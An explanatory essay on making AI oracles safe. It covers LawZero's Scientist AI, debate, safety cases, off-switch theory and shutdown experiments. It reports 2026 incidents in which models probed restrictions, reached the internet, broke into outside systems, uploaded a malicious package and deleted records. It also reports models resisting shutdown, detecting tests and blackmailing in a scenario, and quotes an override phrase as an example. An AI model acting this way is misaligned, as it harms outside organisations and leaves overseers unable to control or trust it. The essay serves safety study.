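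The answers can also be much less useful. For the founder, the rule gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because it starts from what happens with no answer, and the chances drift down from there. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed rule, which has to include every self-consistent number and so gives her everything from 0.10 to 0.90. In his model, reading that answer leaves her chance of success at about 0.41, almost exactly what it would have been if she hadn't asked.

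Somebody has to choose between the two rules, and the choice determines whether the answer this founder gets mentions success at all. Designers can make that choice once, in public, before anyone asks a question, which is much safer than letting the oracle make it case by case.

The wide range, unlike a single number, shows the founder that her prospects depend heavily on what she and her investors believe. She could then ask narrower questions, such as how likely she would be to succeed with £2 million of investment and how likely without it. But if the answers decided whether she took the money, only one of the oracle's two forecasts would ever be tested, as with plans A and B.

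## Can a machine be trained to answer honestly, with no stake in the result?

Most plans for a safe oracle start with a machine that might already have goals and then restrict what it can do. The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train one that never acquires goals. He and his colleagues proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in early 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build it with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

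The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says a language model learns to answer "What would a human say next?", while Scientist AI is meant to answer "What is probably true?" In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the ideal to gravity, which pulls an apple down regardless of who is under the tree. They describe an agent as having intelligence, ways of acting on the world and preferences about what happens. LawZero hopes to build a machine with a great deal of intelligence, few ways of acting and no preferences.

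### How Scientist AI would reach an answer

LawZero would first rewrite the training data. On the internet, "the Earth is flat" looks like any other statement, and a model that learns to continue text learns to produce it. Scientist AI would instead learn from records of who said what. A note that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025 is true even though the claim is false. If somebody flooded the internet with pages about a flat Earth, an ordinary model's answers might start to agree with them, but Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who write such pages. If a web page contained the words "ignore your previous instructions", the machine would treat them as something the page's author wrote, not as an order. LawZero would present only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as plain facts.

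A program called the predictor then estimates how probable a statement is, given all these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability we get by updating an initial estimate, called the prior, on the evidence according to the rules of probability.

For example, suppose 1,000 towns each have a well, and 200 of the wells are polluted. The prior probability that any one well is polluted is 20%. Water companies say the water is clean in 760 of the 800 towns where it is clean (95%), but also in 160 of the 200 towns where it is polluted (80%). So if a company says its water is clean, the probability of pollution falls only to 160 in 920, or 17%. A laboratory's test detects 90% of polluted wells and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, so among those 920 towns it would flag 144 polluted wells and 38 clean ones. If the test flags one of these wells, the probability that it is polluted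 rises to 144 in 182, or 79%.

A model that imitated the company would say the water was clean. The posterior gives the company's statement little weight, because companies say much the same thing whether or not the water is clean. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports something close to the posterior and the effects of its answers don't influence what it reports. An honest answer can still be wrong, as it would be here if the well were one of the 38 clean ones.

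Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for most real questions, because there are too many possible explanations. So a second program, the explainer, generates a few statements that might matter, such as "the company found solvent in the well last March". The predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of them. The explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates every statement it generates. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the explainer to police who bring charges and the predictor to the court that judges those charges.

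Finally, a guardrail releases or withholds the answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if the system says nothing. It then compares the log-odds of the two, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold it. Heitzig, who works outside LawZero, suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It could then release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision, depending on the highest risk in the range.

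In the near term, LawZero aims to use the same guardrail to check other companies' AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

### Training without feedback from the world

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor's training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of a system's answers on the world never influence which system is selected. Reinforcement learning usually lets such effects influence selection, so a chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to flatter them. Scientist AI's score would depend only on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of records. It could learn to predict the effects of its own answers, including harmful effects, but those effects would never change its score.

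This rule forbids rewards for predicted effects as well as actual ones. LawZero couldn't release several versions of the predictor and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, because a version might do well by making the world easier to predict. But its engineers could record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The predictor announces the chance that the next move will be to the right, and any figure it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. It could therefore be perfectly accurate while steering the counter to a particular number, such as 10. To do this, it would have to favour moves to the right at both 5 and −5.

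In this small world, left and right are mirror images, and a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror images alike. If it announces a 70% chance of moving right at 5, it must announce a 70% chance of moving left at −5. It therefore can't push the counter towards 10 from both places, but it could push the counter towards zero from both, because zero is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they don't analyse. The outcomes people worry about most may have few. For example, a world in which nobody can switch the machine off has no obvious mirror image.

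A company could also start selecting predictors for the consequences of their answers again without changing the training code. If it released a new predictor every year and kept whichever design its customers liked best, their reactions would shape predictors much as ratings now shape chatbots.

### What the safety theorem says

A neural network has no coherent goals before training, when its settings are random, and it would have none if training made it a perfect copy of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues' theorem is about the networks that training might produce between those two points.

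They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers anything. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Suppose randomly created predictors are sorted into groups, so that those in each group have about the same training error. R is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is highest. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

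The proof takes only a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues say it is just algebra once we grant that C exists. The important question is whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but that claim depends almost entirely on whether the conditions hold.

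Their argument that R is small starts from the idea that great harm usually takes many steps. Suppose the guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 people who were well when they started using it. The chatbot might need 100 harmful turns with each person, and the guardrail would have to approve every one of those turns. That would take 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

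C should be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors. Training could still make them more common by accident, if they shared some trait with accurate ones.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt this. With enough computing power, the predictor gets arbitrarily close to the posterior, and it is then safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. But the result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

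### Are dangerous predictors really so rare?

Bengio and colleagues make clear that the figure of 10^−20,000 is only an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors in neural networks often have a common cause. Suppose a predictor has failed to learn from its records that constant praise can deepen a delusion. It might misjudge all 10,000 turns for that reason. If one in a hundred predictors with that level of training error had the same failure, R could be about 1%.

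In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues concede that their estimate of how rare dangerous errors are can collapse if those errors barely raise the training error. Experiments would have to show whether they do.

C could also be large. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an online discussion, includes the argument that the model that predicts best is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed thinking is more general than a collection of rules of thumb. One commenter objects that people make predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by confining an agent and asking it for forecasts. That is true, but it doesn't tell us what sort of model fits the observations best.

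Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal-seeker would either reveal itself in the explanations or have to keep making errors on safety questions, which training penalises. They therefore require a reasonable share of the training questions to be about safety. These questions wouldn't help much against a system that could tell when it was being trained and answered them correctly until training ended. However, the predictor would have no memory of earlier questions, which would make a long deception harder to organise.

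LawZero's own researchers have found some evidence that a system might be able to tell when it is being trained. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues report that existing language models can recognise two kinds of interference with their internal workings. One is dropout, a technique developers have used in training that switches off random parts of a network. The researchers discuss whether a model could learn from this that it was in training, whatever text it was reading. Recognising dropout is very different from planning how to exploit it, and the models tested were ordinary language models, not versions of Scientist AI.

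To test their claim that R is small, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors, grouping them by training error and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The search would also have to include very accurate predictors, and almost no randomly created network is accurate.

### Would "true" mean true?

No one has yet published a method for converting the world's text into records of claims. Bengio and colleagues state what the conversion must achieve but leave the algorithm for later. Existing AI could probably do most of the conversion, since attributing a sentence to its author is usually easy. Deciding what counts as a fact is harder. The results table in a medical trial looks like a set of measurements, but it is also a claim by the researchers. If the table is recorded as fact and the researchers made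 it up, the predictor has to treat false results as certain. But recording everything of this kind as a claim would leave few plain facts outside mathematics and instrument readings.

Bengio and colleagues cautiously treat most sources' statements as claims, so the predictor must learn what is true mainly from what people say. For this to work, the explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible reasons why someone made a claim. For example, a round Earth explains what sailors, astronomers and pilots have reported in many languages over many centuries. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the better explanation because one fact can account for many separate claims, but they describe this as a premise that needs testing.

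People also repeat each other's mistakes, so a popular myth can explain many claims too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that language models reproduce falsehoods that are common among people, as we would expect if training had no built-in preference for truth. Unlike those models, Scientist AI would learn from labelled claims, so it might do better, for instance by working out that a thousand pages all copied the same one.

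A harder problem is that the predictor might learn the wrong meaning of "true". It could learn to apply the word to whatever careful experts would agree on. Its answers would then be right in almost every case anyone could check, but wrong where all the experts are wrong, which is where people would most need a superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the predictor's answers stay consistent when people rephrase or translate a question. Those tests would catch an inconsistent idea of truth, but probably not a consistent one that was slightly wrong.

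*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related difficulty. An answer is truthful if it is correct and honest if it matches what the system believes. Developers can't see a system's beliefs, so they can only reward correct answers, and a system trained this way may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. Scientist AI is supposed to reduce the problem by putting its reasons into words. Bengio and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution, because a network might contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations.

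### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden aims, not honest mistakes. In 1928 nobody had evidence that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, so an honest predictor would have put the risk very low and the guardrail would have released Midgley's recipe. That predictor would still have counted as safe under the theorem, which defines danger by the posterior and not by what actually happens.

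The theorem doesn't cover misuse either, since an honest predictor could be as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict access so that members of the public could ask only for facts, and not, for example, what an expert chemist would do in their place to make LSD. A second copy of the system would screen out questions whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

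The theorem also does not show that an agent built on the predictor would be safe. As with any oracle, a short program could turn the predictor's answers into actions, and that program would pursue a result even though the predictor had no stake in it. Bengio and colleagues propose using the guardrail to veto harmful plans. They leave a safety argument for agents to future work, along with the question of what happens when several predictors interact.

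Even for a predictor that only answers questions, small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, the guardrail might pass all of them. If the increases added together, they would total 10, enough to raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that builders would have to check this for each system, perhaps by setting a fixed limit on its total risk. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true in a hospital.

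Somebody also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could survive a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think their own definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the predictor's training. That is less reassuring if the guardrail has to check an AI agent that is itself looking for loopholes.

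### What LawZero has built

In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on Scientist AI was under way and would proceed step by step, with tests of each component. The July paper with the safety theorem is theoretical and reports no trained predictor. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. The dropout study reports experimental results, but on other people's models. The case for Scientist AI is still mostly an argument, and settling it will take experiments that measure, for example, how often a trained predictor misses a harmful action.

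Cost could be a serious obstacle. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, because their argument relies on a predictor that has learned only from labelled records. LawZero would therefore have to repeat the most expensive part of building a modern AI system, with much less money than the leading companies have. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he says LawZero's job is to demonstrate the method, so that donors, governments or AI companies will pay for full-scale training.

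Bengio and colleagues describe an easier first step, in which researchers could further train an existing language model on labelled claims and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. A clear failure would be evidence against the design, though the experiment wouldn't test the theorem.

The finished system's capability is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues argue that in principle it would predict at least as well as a language model, because labelling a claim only adds information, but they haven't tested this. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, Scientist AI averages over them, whereas a human scientist would design an experiment to find out which is right. Separate code could design experiments for Scientist AI. But if Branwen is right that systems get smarter by choosing what to learn, this division would probably make the system less capable.

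Bengio accepts that most leading companies prefer agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). These companies might be more interested in a guardrail than in an oracle, since a guardrail would let them sell the agents they are already building.

### Letting the machines argue

Another way to get honest answers is to accept that the machines have a stake and set them against each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped a person who couldn't find the answer herself might still see which side had the better case.

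Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, works out what perfectly strategic machines would do in one version of this. A question has two possible answers. Every machine knows which is true, and the listener doesn't. The debate goes as follows:

1. The machines take turns to commit to an answer, and each hears the answers before its own.
2. If they all agree, the listener has to accept their answer.
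3. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds. Each piece adds one point to an answer's score, or slightly more or less than one if the answer is true.
4. The listener picks the answer with the higher score, allowing for how likely each seemed at the start. One of the machines that backed it, chosen at random, wins.

Each machine's main goal is to win, but it also has a slight preference about whether the listener ends up right. In one possible case, the truth is slightly easier to argue for, but the machines slightly prefer the listener to be wrong.

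With two machines, both tell the truth. If the first lied, the second could win the debate by telling the truth and take the whole prize instead of half. The first machine predicts this, so it tells the truth, and the second does too because a lie would lose.

With three machines, all of them lie. Two machines can beat one because the larger side presents more evidence. If the first two disagree, the third decides which side wins, and it gets an equal share of the prize either way. It slightly prefers that the listener be mistaken, so it joins the liar. The first two both expect this, so they lie too, because a machine that told the truth alone would lose.

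Sornwanee proves that the pattern holds for any number of machines, with an even number telling the truth and an odd number lying, as long as these preferences and differences in evidence are small enough. If the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the machines slightly prefer the listener to be right, the result reverses. The side with the better evidence wins an evenly split debate, so with an even number of machines the result depends on which answer is easier to support. An odd number, including a single machine like Brown's, can't split evenly, so the result depends on whether the machines prefer the listener to be right or wrong.

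The listener in the model is rather gullible, because she counts the evidence without asking why the machines showed her those pieces and not others. Real people may not be much better, since the AI systems in the persuasion trials were most persuasive when they made the most claims. But the result might change if the listener checked even a few pieces, or if the machines differed in their information or goals. Sornwanee's model also assumes that the machines reason perfectly about each other's choices, which real ones might not do.

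When the machines play this well, they all give the same answer, so no debate takes place and the listener hears no evidence. She sees the same thing whether they are all truthful or all lying. Before choosing how many machines to consult, she would need to know whether the truth was easier to argue for, or whether the machines' goals favored her interests.

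## Can it be tested before it is switched on, and switched off afterwards?

No design guarantees an honest oracle, so its builders would want to test it before anyone relied on it and be able to stop it if the tests missed something. Brown's engineers run no tests, and their switch fails the first time someone tries to use it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the builders ask an oracle 3,000 questions and find no harmful answers. If each answer independently has the same chance p of being harmful, the chance of getting no harmful answers is (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.001, so the builders can be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 0.1%.

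A service that answered 100 million questions a day could pass this test and still give nearly 100,000 harmful answers daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below one in a million, the builders would need about three million trials in a row without one. Even that might not be enough if a single harmful answer could cause a catastrophe.

The calculation also depends on the trials resembling real use. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Another 3,000 laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem, which researchers noticed by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

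Tests can also be unrepresentative without any deception. OpenAI gave its staff a new model that could work alone for long periods, but paused their use of it after incidents that included the model working around an approval system. The company then built new tests from those failures and concluded that a test should match real tasks in length as well as in kind, because each step in a long series can look acceptable even when the overall result is bad.

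### Systems that can recognise a test

Someone at Volkswagen deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI system could end up behaving similarly by accident if it can tell tests from real use and training has given it different habits in each.

Current models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Bengio and colleagues cite other work from 2025 in which models changed their behaviour when they detected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive far less often in the runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test.

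On the other hand, a model that thinks nothing around it is real may be more willing to do damage. In September 2026 Anthropic described a simulated copy of an exercise in which one of its models had attacked real systems. Two newer models sometimes took harmful actions in the copy, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet, and Anthropic was cautious about drawing conclusions from it.

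Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a more capable system will probably be better at spotting their mistakes. Outsiders may notice gaps that a company's staff have missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of the four, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

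Some situations can't be tested in advance. Testers can't give a system real control of a country's power supply just to see what it does, or truthfully tell it that no one can stop it any more. People would find out how a system behaves in these situations only if they really happened.

### Arguing that a machine is safe

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have a similar problem, since they can't cause repeated accidents to measure the failure rate. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is low enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says the company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. The company regards full safety cases as a goal, and admits that making them as rigorous as those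 in aviation will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to make an argument of this kind about a risk to the whole planet. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely. Hans Bethe calculated that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely, and the project went ahead.

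Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a detailed version of the argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first explosions. For each temperature, they compared the energy that fusion would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even when they made very generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. At the temperature where the two were closest, the losses were still about 1.6 times larger, and reaching that temperature would have taken far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering. The three physicists still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

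Nobody can yet make an argument like that about a superintelligence. The physicists had one feared outcome, one chain of events that could lead to it, and well-tested laws for how hot gas loses energy. No comparable laws predict what a trained network will do in a new situation. Unlike nitrogen, a network might also behave differently when it is being tested.

Even a calculation based on known physics can leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert supplied extra fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

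On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet. OpenAI's safety case for the model had assumed that it couldn't do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

### What a connection adds

If a sealed machine gives a dangerous answer, somebody still has to read it and act on it, but a connected machine can act before anyone reads anything. It also has options it lacked when it was tested in isolation, so those tests are a poor guide to how it will behave. In Brown's story, the computers on the ninety-six billion planets may have worked well for centuries before they were connected.

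The model in the September incident was doing an oracle's job. OpenAI had asked it to find some obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it began probing its restrictions and eventually reached a chatbot outside the company. It tested the chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent it 18 requests for help with the task. An automatic stop should have ended the run but didn't, as NDTV Profit reports, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

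OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, even though asking a chatbot for help is a fairly mild offence. Training resumed on 1 October, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, and the company now trains those models without live internet access. It also requires the limits on a model's access to hold even when the model tries to get round them. When OpenAI's staff attacked their own systems to check this, they found previously unknown flaws and further misconfigurations.

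Anthropic has reported worse incidents. In four cases between January and July 2026, its models got into outside organisations' real systems during hacking exercises that an evaluation partner had built. Each model's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the environment wrongly and left it connected. Anthropic describes what the models stated about their situation and what they did:

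- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything it could reach was simulated. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
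- An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and broke into unrelated accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At first it regarded them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking simulated targets. By September it had changed its mind, and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

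Most of the new evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from particular points in the incident, with the facts it saw altered. Making it clearer that the systems were real led the model to acknowledge more risk of harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without what had come before. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems. Having a task to finish seems to have biased how the model read the evidence.

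This kind of bias can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that newer monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happened would have caught all these behaviours. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude, too, that nothing was real. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning, and notes research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual goals.

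Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has since added this exercise to its standard tests, tightened the rules for evaluation partners and isolated its test environments more strictly. It has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

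These incidents are limited evidence because they all happened in exercises where people had told a model to attack something, without the safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between copies and no aims beyond the exercise. But internet access given by mistake isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

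The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An off switch would not have helped in January, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

### When would a machine leave its switch alone?

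In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine that would achieve more of its goal by staying on has a reason to stop people from turning it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would prefer to leave its switch working.

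The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the person about the plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as a first move by nature, which picks the value of the plan. The person knows which value was picked, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.

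Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0. The robot's options have these average values:

- Carrying out the plan at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because she allows the plan only if it is good.

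The robot does best by deferring, and it has no reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If U is the value of the plan and the person always chooses correctly, the robot gains the following by deferring instead of taking its next best option:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the average benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, which is 6 here. The second is the average harm it would risk by going ahead, which is 8. Neither term can be negative, so deferring to a person who always chooses correctly never makes things worse.

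The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.2. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing.

The robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. In the first example, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, so the robot should still defer unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. But a robot that is 99% sure of its plan should go ahead without her if she is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

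Sometimes we would want a machine to prevent people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Unfortunately, a superintelligence might have as much reason to doubt our judgement as the car has to doubt the toddler's. Going ahead without us would produce better results if it were right, but its calculation would look the same if it were confident and wrong.

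The result also depends on two assumptions. First, the robot's goal has to be what is good for the person. If its only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, her decision gives it no useful information, and being switched off is an obstacle. Second, the person has to know whether the plan is good. If everything she knows about the plan comes from the robot, she may be approving whatever it has described most persuasively.

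### Machines that don't mind how long they run

Another approach is to train a machine to have no preference about how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In Thorstad's example, a round lasts two moves, but the agent can add three more by stepping on a button. An ordinary agent often heads for the button because the extra time lets it reach more coins. Cullen and colleagues instead reward the agent for ending up in short and long rounds equally often, and for collecting as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

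An agent like that has no reason to fight for extra time, or to use it when that would help. Thorstad notes that we can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins that can be reached only in a long round. He doubts that existing arguments show this sort of sacrifice is necessary. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, because the request is a strong sign that something has gone wrong.

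This reasoning is much like that of the off-switch game, and it also assumes that the machine cares about what people want. Thorstad accepts that machines won't always do what we want, but thinks it is a much stronger claim that one would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He may be right. But although nobody had asked Claude Mythos 5 to stop, it discounted evidence of real harm until that evidence was unmistakable, so relying on a machine to interpret a warning fairly may be unwise.

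### Do current models resist shutdown?

The most thorough experiment so far is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Thorstad reviews. They had 13 leading models solve a series of maths problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

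The models had conflicting instructions, which makes this result less alarming than it looks. Their task was to solve the problems, and nobody had told them that allowing the shutdown was more important. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

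Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models clearer instructions. When they explained that the models could allow the shutdown by continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system was going to replace them. A strong drive to survive should have made the models keep resisting in that case.

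Conflicting instructions therefore explain most of what Schlatter and colleagues saw. Thorstad adds that they used only one kind of task, that nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. However, a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task can be just as hard to stop as one that resists to preserve itself. Few people would accept an emergency shutdown that worked only when the request was phrased correctly, or one that failed 2% of the time.

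### OpenAI's 35-second halt

A switch that works whether or not the machine cooperates would be safer. In 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that much safety work was in software and that it assumed people could pull the plug, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. He wanted kill switches built into the hardware.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system called Control Room, which Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes. It works like this:

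1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room. Any job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room.
3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated and refuses all its later requests.
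4. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job's requests are refused.

The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order. The delay comes from temporary storage that helps the system handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Control Room covers research jobs, and the company has other ways to withdraw its public products. Shutdown doesn't require the model's cooperation, so any tendency to resist shouldn't matter unless the model can break into Control Room or get its output from somewhere else.

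The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop the job, and in OpenAI's incidents the delay came before that decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the company's agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and had reached accounts at other companies.

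In August OpenAI tightened its procedures. Fortune reports that monitors were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that the run had to pause unless staff established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A month later, the model that contacted the chatbot ran for two and a half hours after the alert. Control Room should help when an automatic stop fails, but it can't ensure that the person on call takes an alert seriously.

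Halting a machine also doesn't undo what it has already done. If Control Room had stopped Claude Mythos 5 after its package was online, the 15 systems could still have installed the package. A copy running on somebody else's computers would never check in with Control Room. People who had read an oracle's answers would still know them after it was stopped.

### Leaving it on because people need it

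An off switch can work perfectly and still be useless if nobody is willing to press it. In the off-switch game, switching the machine off is worth 0. Suppose instead that the machine runs a city's hospitals and power stations, and the damage from switching it off makes that choice worth −25. A plan worth −20 is now the better of two bad options. A sensible person who knows exactly what the machine is about to do will let it go ahead, without the machine having to resist.

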